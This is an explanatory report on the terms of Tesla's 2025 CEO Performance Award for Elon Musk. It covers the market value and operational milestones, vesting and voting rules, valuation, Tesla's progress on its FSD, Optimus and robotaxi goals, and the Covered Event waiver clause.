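# Tesla's 2025 CEO Performance Award and Its AI and Robotics Milestones

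## What the award is and how shares are earned

The 2025 CEO Performance Award is a grant of 423,743,904 Tesla shares to Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. Tesla made the grant on 3 September 2025, and shareholders approved it on 6 November. Musk has ten years from the grant date to earn the shares, which are divided into 12 equal parts called tranches. He earns each tranche only when Tesla has reached a set stock market value and met a set number of operating goals. Three of the operating goals concern driving software, robots and driverless taxis, which are all built on artificial intelligence.

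The whole award is about 12% of the company, or roughly $1 trillion of stock at $8.5 trillion, the highest market value in the agreement. The shares are restricted, so Tesla has issued them in Musk's name, but he cannot yet sell them and may still lose them. The terms below come from the signed agreement, which is an exhibit to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

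### The 2018 award and the interim award

Tesla gave Musk a similar award in 2018. It granted him options, which are rights to buy stock at a fixed price, in 12 tranches of about 1% of the company each, tied to market value and operating milestones. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package* (O'Connell, 2025) puts the package's initial value at about $56 billion. Tesla had met all of the milestones by early 2023, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025). But a shareholder with nine shares had sued, according to Cape Gazette's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Chancery Court's Tesla decision* (2025), and won in January 2024. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes in the state where Tesla was then incorporated, found that Musk was Tesla's controlling stockholder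 and had failed to show that the package was fair to the company. The court ordered rescission, which cancelled the award.

Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas later that year and asked its shareholders to ratify the 2018 award. Holders of 72% of the voting shares not owned by Musk or his brother Kimbal approved it, according to Tesla's *Commitments and Contingencies*. On 2 December 2024, the court still refused to revise its opinion, and Tesla and its directors appealed.

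Musk had said publicly that to stay he would need at least a 25% voting interest and some assurance that Tesla would pay him for the work the 2018 award had covered, according to the pay consultancy Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025). In January 2025 the board set up a committee of disinterested directors to decide whether and how to keep him. In August, Tesla (2025) disclosed an interim award of restricted stock. It covered 96 million shares, worth about $30 billion, at the 2018 price of $23.34 a share, provided he served two more years, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Gives Musk $30 Billion Award, Saying ‘Deal Is a Deal’* (2025). The far larger performance award followed a month later.

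Shareholders therefore voted on the 2025 award while the 2018 options were still cancelled. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the options six weeks later, on 19 December 2025. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025), the court held that rescission was the wrong remedy and did not decide whether the package had been fair. Bell, Kristy and Grasso add in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* that the shareholder who sued received $1 in nominal damages.

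The litigation ended with a final order on 18 March 2026. Tesla's *Form S-8* (2026) reports that, as a result, Musk forfeited the interim award in full. He agreed on 21 April 2026 to exercise all 303,960,630 of the 2018 options by 15 August, and the resulting shares vest on 19 January 2028 if he is still in service. At the April share price of about $377, these shares were worth about $115 billion, compared with a purchase price of $7.1 billion. The 2025 award is in addition to these shares.

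### The two sets of milestones

Each tranche of the 2025 award contains 35,311,992 shares, and each has its own line in the agreement's first table.

| Tranche | Market value milestone | Operational milestones needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 trillion | any 1 |
| 2 | $2.5 trillion | any 2 |
| 3 | $3.0 trillion | any 3 |
| 4 | $3.5 trillion | any 4 |
| 5 | $4.0 trillion | any 5 |
| 6 | $4.5 trillion | any 6 |
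| 7 | $5.0 trillion | any 7 |
| 8 | $5.5 trillion | any 8 |
| 9 | $6.0 trillion | any 9 |
| 10 | $6.5 trillion | any 10 |
| 11 | $7.5 trillion | any 11 |
| 12 | $8.5 trillion | all 12 |

The operational milestones are four product goals and eight levels of profit. FSD, in the table below, stands for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software.

| Product goals | Adjusted EBITDA over four quarters |
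|---|---|
| 20 million Tesla vehicles delivered | $50 billion |
| 10 million active FSD subscriptions | $80 billion |
| 1 million bots delivered | $130 billion |
| 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation | $210 billion |
| | $300 billion |
| | $400 billion |
| | $400 billion, in a second period |
| | $400 billion, in a third period |

Tesla can meet the operational milestones in any order, and none is tied to a particular tranche. The number of tranches Musk earns is in effect the smaller of the number of market value milestones reached and the number of operational milestones met. If Tesla were worth $5 trillion, it would have reached seven market value milestones, but if it had met only three operational milestones, Musk would have earned three tranches. Meeting a fourth operational milestone would immediately earn Musk a fourth tranche, even if the market value had since dropped, because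 milestones still count after the market value falls.

Adjusted EBITDA is net income before interest, tax, depreciation, amortization, impairment, stock-based pay, and gains or losses on digital assets such as bitcoin. Tesla's was about $13 billion when shareholders voted, according to Meridian. The agreement uses the total for four consecutive quarters. The four-quarter periods for the three $400 billion milestones cannot overlap, so the full award requires Tesla to earn at least $1.2 trillion by this measure over three separate periods.

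The award expires on 3 September 2035, and the last quarter to end before then closes on 30 June 2035. To fit in three full years by that date, Tesla would have to start its first $400 billion year no later than July 2032.

Tesla averages its market value over two periods so that a brief peak does not meet a milestone. On every trading day, it multiplies the number of outstanding shares by the closing price, then averages the results over the past six calendar months and over the past thirty days. Both averages must reach the milestone. If the company were worth $2.4 trillion for four months and then $1.5 trillion for two, its six-month average would be about $2.1 trillion, but it would miss the $2 trillion milestone because its thirty-day average would be $1.5 trillion.

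Tesla also cannot reach the milestones simply by buying large companies. If it acquires a company for more than $20 billion, every market value milestone it has not yet reached rises by the purchase price. A similar rule raises the profit milestones when the acquired company's adjusted EBITDA exceeds $2 billion. Large spin-offs lower the milestones in the same way.

### From earned shares to shares Musk can sell

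Musk earns shares only after the board, or one of its committees, certifies that Tesla has met the milestones. Certification requires a majority of the directors who have no personal interest in the matter. Those directors also make the final decision on how to interpret and count the operational milestones, provided they act in good faith. Musk can ask for an assessment in writing at any time.

Tranches 11 and 12 also require a framework for choosing the next chief executive, developed by Musk and approved by the directors. One way to satisfy this condition is for Musk to hand the post to a successor and stay on as the executive in charge of product development or operations. If the disinterested directors approve, that role also counts as continued service under the award, so Musk could keep earning shares after stepping down as chief executive.

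Certification turns a tranche into earned shares, which Musk still does not fully own. They vest, or become his to keep, on one of two dates:

- Shares that Musk earns by 3 September 2030 vest on 3 March 2033, seven and a half years after the grant.
- Shares that Musk earns after that vest on 3 September 2035, the tenth anniversary.

If Musk resigns before the relevant vesting date, he loses even the shares he has earned. Earned shares vest immediately if Tesla dismisses him without cause, if he dies or becomes disabled, or if control of the company changes. According to Tesla's summary for shareholders, Musk would lose every unvested share, including earned ones, if Tesla missed any milestone by 2035. Under the agreement itself, which takes precedence, he would lose only the tranches whose milestones Tesla had not met.

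Musk may not sell the shares until they have vested and five years have passed since he earned them, except to pay tax on them or as part of a change in control. He could sell a tranche earned in September 2027 when it vested in March 2033. A tranche earned in September 2034 would vest a year later, but he could not sell it until September 2039.

### Who votes the shares

Voting rights follow a different timetable from ownership, which matters because Musk has said he wants a quarter of the voting power. Musk's insider report, reproduced in PortfolioSavvy's *Elon Musk* (2025), shows that Tesla issued all the restricted shares on 6 November 2025. Until Musk earns them, he has no say in how they are voted. Tesla's corporate secretary holds an irrevocable proxy and must vote them in the same proportions as all other shares. If 70% of the other votes favour a proposal, the secretary votes 70%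 of the unearned shares for it, so they don't change the result.

Once Musk earns a tranche, he can vote all of its shares as he likes, years before they vest and before Tesla makes the deduction described below. Based on the insider report, he had about 413 million shares in trust, not counting the new award or the interim one. If he also exercised his 2018 options, paying in cash, and earned all 12 tranches, he would have about 1.14 billion shares. That would give him about 29% of the votes, based on Tesla's early 2026 share count adjusted for those options and the cancelled interim award. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that Musk sells no shares and Tesla issues no other new stock.

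### What the award is worth

Under the agreement, Musk gains only from the rise in Tesla's share price after the grant. When shares vest, Tesla deducts an offset of $334.09 per share, the closing price on 3 September 2025. Musk can pay the offset in cash or let Tesla withhold shares of equal value. If the share price on the vesting date is at or below $334.09, the offset cancels the tranche's entire value.

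The full award is usually valued at about $878 billion, which is 12% of $8.5 trillion ($1.02 trillion) minus an offset of about $142 billion on 423,743,904 shares. Tranche 1 alone comes to about $8 billion, which is 1% of $2 trillion ($20 billion) minus an offset of $11.8 billion. Both calculations assume that Tesla is still worth the milestone value when the shares vest.

The payoff climbs steeply because each milestone adds a tranche and raises the value of those already earned. Five tranches are worth about $141 billion after the offset at a market value of $4 trillion, and ten are worth about $532 billion at $6.5 trillion. Reaching the last two milestones adds nearly $350 billion, bringing the total for all twelve tranches to $878 billion.

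These figures are slightly too high because they treat each tranche as exactly 1% of Tesla. The 12% comes from an adjusted share count of about 3.53 billion, which excludes the award's own shares. The market value test includes them because it uses all outstanding shares, with no exception for restricted ones. The published counts are consistent with this reading. Before the vote, Glass Lewis (2025), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, listed 3,325.2 million shares outstanding. In an amendment to its annual report, Tesla (2026) listed 3,752.4 million as of 23 January 2026. The award accounts for almost all of the increase of about 427 million.

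Counting the restricted shares makes the milestones easier for Musk to reach, because more shares at the same price add up to a higher market value. Based on the January 2026 share count, Tesla would pass $2 trillion at about $533 a share, compared with about $601 without the award's shares. But counting them also means the award is only 11.3% of the company, and issuing more shares, including those from the 2018 options, would reduce that percentage further. At $8.5 trillion, the share price would be about $2,265 and the award would be worth about $960 billion, or about $818 billion after the offset. Tranche 1 would be worth about $7 billion after the offset.

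How Musk pays the offset also affects how much the award is worth to him. Meridian modeled a case where Musk earns seven tranches in the first five years, Tesla is worth $5 trillion when they vest in 2033, and the other five tranches vest at $8.5 trillion in 2035. If Musk pays in shares, he gives up about 76 million and keeps 348 million, worth $914.8 billion. He gives up most of the 76 million in 2033, at the lower price, so he misses their later rise. Meridian's share prices imply only about 3.23 billion shares outstanding, so its share count omits the award's own shares. The same calculation with the January 2026 share count leaves Musk about 336 million shares, worth roughly $760 billion.

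Tesla's preliminary estimate of the award's fair value was $87.75 billion, about a tenth of the $878 billion. The larger figure is the payout in 2035 dollars if everything succeeds, while fair value is an estimate of what the uncertain claim is worth when the company grants it. On the grant date, the shares had a market price of about $142 billion and the offset was the same amount, so the award had no immediate value. Its worth lay entirely in the chance of large gains later, and Musk gets nothing in the many possible futures in which Tesla never sustains a value of $2 trillion.

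Smaller payouts also contribute to the estimate, so the ratio does not imply a 10% chance of full success. It is also not a forecast for robots or robotaxis, because under US accounting rules the chance of missing a market value target lowers an award's fair value but the chance of missing an operating goal does not. Operating goals instead affect whether and when the company records the cost.

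## What the AI and robotics goals require and how far Tesla has come

In the signed agreement, Tesla calls the subscription, robot and robotaxi milestones "New Product Goals". Their definitions are short and loose in places, so the disinterested directors have to decide some unclear cases.

### Ten million FSD subscriptions

Tesla meets this goal if the daily number of FSD subscriptions averages at least ten million over three consecutive months. A subscription is any paid access to FSD through a Tesla account, whether the customer pays repeatedly or once for an indefinite period. Free trials do not count, and a customer with two subscriptions counts twice. Someone other than Tesla must pay, so subscriptions that Tesla buys for its own cars do not count. There is no minimum price, so a subscription at $5 a month would count as much as one at $99, the monthly price that the news aggregator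 Particle News reported in early 2026.

The Full Self-Driving (FSD) goal does not require a car that can drive without human supervision. The agreement defines FSD as an advanced driving system capable of "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". That wording appears to cover FSD (Supervised), the version Tesla sells to customers, which needs a driver who watches the road and can take over. Tesla counts supervised subscriptions under this definition. Its quarterly *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) includes a subscription figure compiled that way, although no customer yet had an unsupervised version. George, in *Tesla Says It Has 1.1 Million Full Self-Driving Subscribers, Amid Controveries*, also treated the first published count as one of supervised subscriptions, and noted that the software faced numerous safety investigations.

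The definition includes no minimum level of functionality, so it is unclear how much less than FSD (Supervised) would still qualify. On a generous reading, a cheap package that only kept a car in its lane on motorways might offer "similar functionality", though the directors' duty of good faith probably rules this out.

Tesla published its first count in January 2026. The figures below come from its Q2 update, except the last, which comes from *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Tencent News report on the Q3 results.

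| End of quarter | Active FSD subscriptions | Added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 0.95 million | |
| Q3 2025 | 1.04 million | 90,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 1.10 million | 60,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.28 million | 180,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 million | 200,000 |
| Q3 2026 | 1.74 million | 260,000 |

To get from 1.74 million subscriptions to ten million by September 2035, Tesla needs growth of about 22% a year. Subscriptions grew 67% in the year to September 2026. Even if quarterly additions stayed at 260,000, Tesla would reach ten million around September 2034, a year before the deadline.

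Keeping up that pace may get harder, though, because the mix of customers is changing. About 70% of the first 1.1 million "subscribers" had bought the software outright, according to Electrek's *Tesla discloses ‘FSD subscriber’ count for the first time*. Those owners stay in the count without paying again. Tesla has since been phasing out one-off purchases, so growth now comes mainly from monthly customers, who can cancel. As their number grows, Tesla has to replace more cancellations before the total can rise.

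New cars in North America can also add only a limited number of subscriptions. More than 75% of Tesla's deliveries there included an FSD subscription in the third quarter of 2026, up from more than 55% in the second. Further growth has to come from higher sales, owners of older cars, or other markets. FSD was available in nine EU countries, with more than 100,000 users, and Tesla was still seeking broader approval in China. Worldwide, active subscriptions equal about 17% of all the vehicles Tesla has delivered. If Tesla had delivered 20 million vehicles, the goal of ten million subscriptions would require one for every two delivered.

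### One million robots

The agreement defines a "Bot" as "any robot or other physical product with mobility using artificial intelligence" that Tesla makes or has made for it, other than a vehicle. It names Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, as the example. The definition does not require a humanoid form or set a minimum price or capability, so read literally, a robot vacuum cleaner or a walking toy would count as much as an Optimus. The total includes every Bot delivered since the grant date, even one that later breaks down, and unlike the other two goals, it does not use a three-month average.

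A robot is delivered when control of it first passes to a third party. Tesla is putting its first robots to work in its own operations, so those robots probably do not count. Moving them to a subsidiary would not change this, since "Company" in this part of the agreement includes Tesla's subsidiaries. The definition of delivery makes an exception for cars that Tesla keeps and runs as robotaxis, which count as delivered when they enter service. It has no matching exception for robots, which is the best evidence that robots in Tesla's own factories fall outside the goal. However, Tesla may also use a "similar measure" consistent with the way its financial statements record such transactions, so a later change in its accounting could give the directors grounds to include robots that Tesla uses itself.

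A robot leased to another manufacturer would probably count, because Tesla's vehicle deliveries already include cars on operating leases, 7,580 of them in the second quarter of 2026. A robot sold to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, would probably count too, because the agreement doesn't exclude buyers connected to Musk. SpaceX is already a customer. Tesla's report for the first quarter of 2026 records $87 million of revenue from selling it Megapack batteries (Tesla, 2026).

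Tesla started making Optimus in the third quarter of 2026 at its Fremont factory in California, where the robot's production line replaced those for the Model S and Model X. On the results call in October, Musk said Tesla planned to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that would practise tasks in simulation and in the real world. Tesla's cars collect training data on the road every day, but Optimus has no such fleet. According to 苏, Musk also said that the robot's AI, mechanical design, safety and durability all needed much more work. He expected to solve these problems and begin deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027, so no robots yet count towards the award's goal of one million.

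Musk's target is to build 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招* (郭, 2026). In 苏's account of the same call, Musk was more guarded, saying it would take at least a year, and perhaps longer, to reach this capacity. At 20,000 a week, Tesla would build a million robots in 50 weeks, so if it hit the target on time and delivered every robot to an outside customer, it would meet the goal around the end of 2028. Tesla could also fall far short of the target and still meet the goal, because it would need to deliver an average of only about 2,500 robots a week from January 2028 to reach a million by September 2035.

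Musk's earlier forecasts are a reason to use the lower figure. Tesla originally planned to build 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, according to the brokerage news service Longport, which cited reports that Musk had dropped the 2025 target mainly because of problems with the robot's hand. Tesla will also miss the 2026 target, since the Fremont line was only in its early stages in October 2026. Musk's forecast for the start of production was more accurate. In October 2025 he expected a production line to start up by the end of 2026, according to StatementDog's earnings call transcript, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, and Tesla beat that date by a few months. But the award depends on volume, and his volume forecasts have been the least accurate.

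### One million robotaxis

The third goal requires a daily average of at least one million robotaxis in commercial service over three consecutive months. Tesla, or someone acting on its behalf, must operate them. A robotaxi is a vehicle that uses FSD to offer transport "without a human driver in the vehicle". It can be a Cybercab, which Tesla designed for this purpose, or an ordinary Model Y. The definition does not require Tesla to have built the vehicle.

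Cars with a safety driver do not qualify. That excludes Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area, which still used them in July 2026. It is less clear whether a car qualifies if an employee monitors it from another seat. In October 2025, according to Longport, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, said cars in Austin had travelled 250,000 miles without a driver, although Musk was still predicting when most of the city's robotaxis would stop needing a safety driver. If the directors defined "driver" as loosely, monitored cars could count. Tesla's published figures suggest a stricter reading, because its cumulative vehicle count under the award adds only "unsupervised Robotaxis" placed into service. Monitoring from a remote centre does not disqualify a car, because the staff are not in the vehicle.

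Customers' own cars could matter more. Elluswamy expects the first of them to join the robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027. A private car that takes passengers through Tesla's service is plausibly operating on Tesla's behalf. The case would be weaker for Cybercabs that a taxi firm bought and ran under its own brand. The definition has no minimum number of trips or hours, so a private car that gave one ride a day might count the same as a Cybercab that ran around the clock. The directors would have to decide whether a car that was available all day but carried nobody was "commercially operated".

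By July 2026 the robotaxi service covered seven metropolitan areas. It offered rides without a safety driver in six of them: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Cybercabs joined the Austin service on 3 September, and Musk said in October that the Cybercab fleet there had grown tenfold in about a month. By the end of September, Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles (3.2 million kilometres) unsupervised.

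The mileage allows a rough estimate of the driverless fleet's size, since neither the Q2 update nor the coverage of the October call gives a total. Most of the 2 million miles fell in the third quarter. If mileage grew by about 15% a week, a rate discussed on the October call, the cars were covering roughly 39,000 miles a day by the end of September. If each car drove 100 to 200 miles a day, the fleet had 200 to 400 cars. Tesla would have to multiply a fleet of that size by about 2.5 every year to average a million cars by the deadline.

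Production is also a constraint. Tesla puts the installed capacity of its Cybercab line in Texas at more than 125,000 cars a year. At 125,000 a year, building a million would take eight years, which barely fits in the time left, even if none wear out. Tesla will therefore need more capacity, customers' cars, or both. Elluswamy says the Model Y runs the same software as the Cybercab. A tenth of the Teslas delivered so far would be enough to reach a million, but how many could drive unsupervised depends on their hardware and on regulators. Regulatory restrictions can also become grounds for waiving the goal.

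Musk's forecasts have a mixed record here too. In October 2025, Tesla expected to operate in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of the year and to have removed safety drivers from at least parts of Austin, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. Tesla was running driverless rides in Austin by late January 2026, close to the forecast, but had reached only seven metropolitan areas by July 2026.

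### Double counting and the missing safety test

One car can count towards several goals. In the agreement's example, a customer buys a Tesla, pays for FSD and puts the car into service as a robotaxi, which adds one to the vehicle, subscription and robotaxi counts. A Cybercab that Tesla owns adds only to the vehicle and robotaxi counts, because Tesla cannot pay itself for a subscription. A single fleet of customers' cars could contribute to three operational milestones, and meeting all three would be enough for three tranches if Tesla's market value reached $3 trillion. Robots count separately because no product can be both a Bot and a vehicle.

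None of the AI product goals has a safety condition. Tesla does not have to show that FSD crashes less often than human drivers or that its robots can do useful work. The robotaxi goal comes closest to a test of capability, because the cars must complete commercial trips with nobody driving. The FSD goal is a count of payments, and the robot goal is a count of deliveries.

Subscriptions therefore continue to count while regulators investigate the software, and a verdict against Tesla over FSD would not lower the count unless customers cancelled. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida found Tesla 33% at fault in a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its more basic driver-assistance system. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla appealed in March 2026.

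Safety can still affect the award indirectly. A run of serious crashes could make Tesla lose customers and operating permits, and push its market value below the level a tranche requires. But these effects depend on outsiders learning of a problem and reacting to it. If they did not, or reacted only after Tesla had met the milestone, the goals' terms would not reduce the shares Musk earned.

### The vehicle and profit goals

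Tesla is much further along with its fourth product goal, 20 million vehicles. The count includes every vehicle since its first car and had passed ten million by the end of September 2026. Tesla delivered about 1.7 million vehicles in the preceding four quarters, and at that rate it would reach 20 million in 2032.

Tesla's adjusted EBITDA for the four quarters to June 2026 was $15.3 billion, less than a third of the $50 billion that the lowest profit milestone requires. In the second quarter of 2026, it was down 4% from a year earlier. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports that operating income fell 56% in the third quarter as spending on AI and Optimus rose. For now, pursuing the AI product goals is making the profit goals harder to reach. The cost of the award itself does not have this effect, because adjusted EBITDA excludes stock-based pay.

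### Which goals Tesla considers probable

For accounting purposes, Tesla also has to judge which operational milestones it will probably meet. It begins to record the cost of a tranche once it considers one probable, however far away the next market value milestone is. As of 31 March 2026, the only one of the 12 it considered probable was the delivery of 20 million vehicles. Tesla recorded $260 million for the award in that quarter and expected to record another $9.97 billion for the same milestone over the next 9.4 years. The remaining milestones, including all three AI product goals, would add between $105.8 billion and $120.4 billion if Tesla came to consider them probable.

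These sums are well above the preliminary fair value of $87.75 billion, probably because accounting rules fix an award's value when shareholders approve it, and by November 2025 Tesla's shares had risen far above their September price.

Musk was already talking of a million Optimus robots a year in October 2025, but in its accounts five months later, Tesla did not consider it probable that it would deliver a million in total by 2035. A goal can have a fair chance of success without being "probable", and Tesla describes the assessment as subjective, so this does not mean Tesla expected to fail. The cautious assessment also lets Tesla record the expense of the award later.

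Tesla's judgement that the subscription goal is less than probable may be the first to change. Tesla added about 180,000 subscriptions in the first quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would not have reached ten million until 2038. At the third quarter's pace, it would get there in 2034. If that pace continues, Tesla will find its judgement harder to defend, and once it considers the goal probable, it must start recording the cost of a second tranche.

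## How shares can be earned without the AI and robotics goals

Musk can earn shares even if Tesla meets none of the AI product goals. Tesla can meet its vehicle and profit goals instead. The directors can also waive missing operational milestones if outside events have badly set back an AI product goal. If another company takes over Tesla, the operational milestones no longer apply. In every case, Tesla's market value must still reach at least $2 trillion.

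### Vehicles and profit alone

Because operational milestones count in any order, the vehicle goal and the eight profit goals are enough for nine tranches. The table assumes that Tesla meets the vehicle goal first and then the profit goals from lowest to highest. The values treat each tranche as 1% of Tesla and subtract the offset.

| Tranches earned | Market value | Milestone added | Total value after offset |
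|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 trillion | 20 million vehicles | $8 billion |
| 2 | $2.5 trillion | $50 billion adjusted EBITDA | $26 billion |
| 3 | $3.0 trillion | $80 billion | $55 billion |
| 4 | $3.5 trillion | $130 billion | $93 billion |
| 5 | $4.0 trillion | $210 billion | $141 billion |
| 6 | $4.5 trillion | $300 billion | $199 billion |
| 7 | $5.0 trillion | $400 billion | $267 billion |
| 8 | $5.5 trillion | $400 billion, second period | $346 billion |
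| 9 | $6.0 trillion | $400 billion, third period | $434 billion |

If Tesla's value then rose to $8.5 trillion, the same nine tranches would be worth about $659 billion. Meeting all three AI product goals as well would add about $220 billion, a quarter of the full award.

The first rows of the table are much more realistic than the last. Tesla needs to deliver only about 1.1 million vehicles a year to meet the vehicle goal by 2035, well below its current rate. The profit goals are much further off, and the highest, $400 billion, is about 26 times Tesla's recent adjusted EBITDA. Tesla seems unlikely to earn that from cars alone, so if it met all eight profit goals, it would probably be selling AI products on a huge scale, even if it fell short of a million robots or robotaxis.

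Before the shareholder vote, Reuters' *Musk's Tesla package pays him billions even if he misses Mars-shot goals* highlighted the smaller payouts. Musk would earn $26.4 billion if Tesla met any two product goals and reached a market value of $2.5 trillion, and $54.6 billion if it met three and reached $3 trillion. The research firm Equilar calculated that $26 billion was more than the combined lifetime pay of the next eight best-paid chief executives. Every milestone counts equally, so ten million FSD subscriptions would earn Musk as much as a fivefold rise in profit to $80 billion.

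These examples still rely partly on the AI product goals. After vehicles, the easiest product goal is FSD subscriptions. If Tesla missed that goal too, Musk could not earn a second tranche in the ordinary way until adjusted EBITDA reached $50 billion.

The market value milestones may also be easier to meet than they look. Reuters calculated that Tesla would reach $2 trillion by 2035 if its shares rose 6.4% a year from the grant date, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies had averaged 8.5% a year over 30 years. Counting the award's own shares lowers the required rise to about 4.8% a year. If Tesla's shares rose 8.5% a year, the company would be worth about $2.8 trillion by 2035, based on its share count in January 2026. The award does not compare Tesla with the wider market, so a general rise in share prices could be enough to meet the first two market value milestones.

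A spokesperson for the board replied that the award was worth nothing to Musk until Tesla nearly doubled in value and met an operational milestone. If Tesla reached $2.5 trillion, the owners of its other shares would have gained about $1.1 trillion since the grant, and Musk's two tranches would equal about 2% of that gain. This is a good answer to the charge that Musk could grow rich while other shareholders did not, but a weaker one to the charge that Tesla would be paying him for growth that investors could have had from an index fund.

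Kevin Murphy, a finance professor who testified for Tesla in the case over the 2018 award, accepted that the vehicle goal and the $2 trillion market value would not be very hard to reach. But he thought Musk would care little about a "handful of billions" and more about historic technological achievements. In *Elon Musk has started work toward his $1 trillion Tesla pay package*, Tully (2025) suggested that the nearer goals may be too easy and the largest almost impossible.

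### The Covered Event clause

The agreement makes an exception for a Covered Event, which is anything outside Tesla's control that has a "substantial adverse impact" on its ability to meet an AI product goal. Tesla lists natural disasters, wars and pandemics as examples, along with laws, enforcement policies and other government "action or inaction" that restricts FSD, robots or robotaxis. Harm to the vehicle goal or the profit goals does not trigger the exception.

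After a Covered Event, Musk can earn a tranche without the usual number of operational milestones, but only on market values measured after 3 September 2028. Tesla's one-year average market value must reach the milestone, and so must the usual six-month and thirty-day averages. If Tesla were worth $1.5 trillion for six months and $2.3 trillion for the next six, it would meet the $2 trillion milestone under the usual test but not under the exception, because its one-year average would be $1.9 trillion.

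It is unclear how many operational milestones the directors could waive. If the clause is read literally, harm to a single AI product goal removes the operational requirement for every tranche, including the profit goals, so Musk could earn shares on market value alone. On a narrower reading, only the affected goals count as met. A sentence stating that one event may harm more than one AI product goal supports this reading, because it would be pointless if harm to one goal were enough to waive everything. The clause's heading, "Deemed Achievement of New Product Goals", also suggests the narrower reading, but under another clause headings do not affect interpretation.

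Glass Lewis warned before the vote that Musk could earn at least three tranches without meeting any operational milestone, as Ewing reported in *Control of Tesla Is at Stake in Vote* (2025). On the narrow reading, he could earn no more than three that way, even if outside events harmed all three AI product goals. The literal reading sets no such limit. At a market value of $3 trillion, three tranches would be worth about $55 billion after the offset.

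The clause is reasonable because a government could ban driverless taxis for reasons unrelated to how well Tesla's worked, and without it Musk would lose shares over a decision he could not control. His supporters told Ewing that the board needed some leeway because markets and technology could change. Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, stressed that the market value milestones have no escape clause. A serious ban would probably also lower Tesla's market value, making those milestones harder to reach.

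But market value is a weak safeguard when it depends on products that Tesla has yet to sell. Seth Goldstein, an analyst at Morningstar, told Reuters that Tesla's value was already largely based on "future products that don't exist today". Investors could keep the company's value above $2 trillion in the hope that regulators would relent, and Musk would then earn shares without Tesla ever having put large numbers of robotaxis on the road. The clause also works only in Musk's favour, because the goals do not rise if a government relaxes its rules.

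### The Cybercab inquiry

A dispute over the Cybercab shows how hard it could be to decide whether a regulation counts as a Covered Event. US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service on 3 September 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into their certification the same day. In its opening notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA estimated that the inquiry covered 1,000 cars and planned to examine how far Tesla had relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply to them. Tesla insists that the rules on manual controls do not apply, DaSilva reported in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*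 (2026).

NHTSA then ordered Tesla to answer questions under oath by 30 September, with $139 million at stake, according to Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026). The agency asked whether the certification relied on temporarily fitted driving controls and whether passengers could move the car with its touchscreen. Tesla replied, but the public version contained no information, according to Rivers's *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026).

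If NHTSA rejected the certification, Tesla could apply for an exemption. Exemptions cover at most 2,500 cars without manual controls per manufacturer each year, according to 凤凰网's *无方向盘无踏板，美监管机构要求特斯拉限期解释Cybercab认证问题* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters' coverage. Over nine years, that would allow at most 22,500 Cybercabs, about 2% of the million robotaxis Tesla needs.

A limit that tight would look like substantial harm, but it is less clear that the cause would be outside Tesla's control. Tesla chose to build a car without a steering wheel when the standards were in force. It could also use the Model Y, which has manual controls and runs the same software. But the definition of a Covered Event does not require the event to be new or unforeseen, so the directors could defend either conclusion.

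Musk might also argue that slow rule-making qualifies as government inaction. NHTSA has begun work on eight changes to its vehicle standards, but the existing standards stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). So far there is little sign of substantial harm. The Cybercab fleet in Austin was growing in October, and the Trump administration plans to drop the requirement for manual controls, a change Tesla supports.

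A restriction prompted by crashes would be more troubling, because a safety failure could then, in principle, help Musk earn shares. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas equipped with FSD after more than 50 reports of traffic-safety violations and a series of crashes. If NHTSA restricted the software, the restriction would fit one of the agreement's examples of a Covered Event. The directors ought to find that faults in Tesla's own software were within its control, but the clause does not expressly exclude restrictions that Tesla brought on itself.

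### The board's power to interpret the terms

The disinterested directors would settle all these questions. Any decision they make in good faith binds Tesla, Musk and "all other interested persons", and they are not personally liable for it. They also must not unreasonably withhold or delay an approval. This rule gives Musk grounds to complain if they are too strict, but does not protect other shareholders if they are too generous.

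Shareholders would find it hard to challenge a generous decision in court. Texas law let Tesla bar shareholders with less than 3% of the company, a stake worth about $49 billion in early December 2026, from suing on its behalf. Smaller investors can combine their holdings, but Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, called that impractical. The pension fund he oversees owned about $1.5 billion of Tesla stock.

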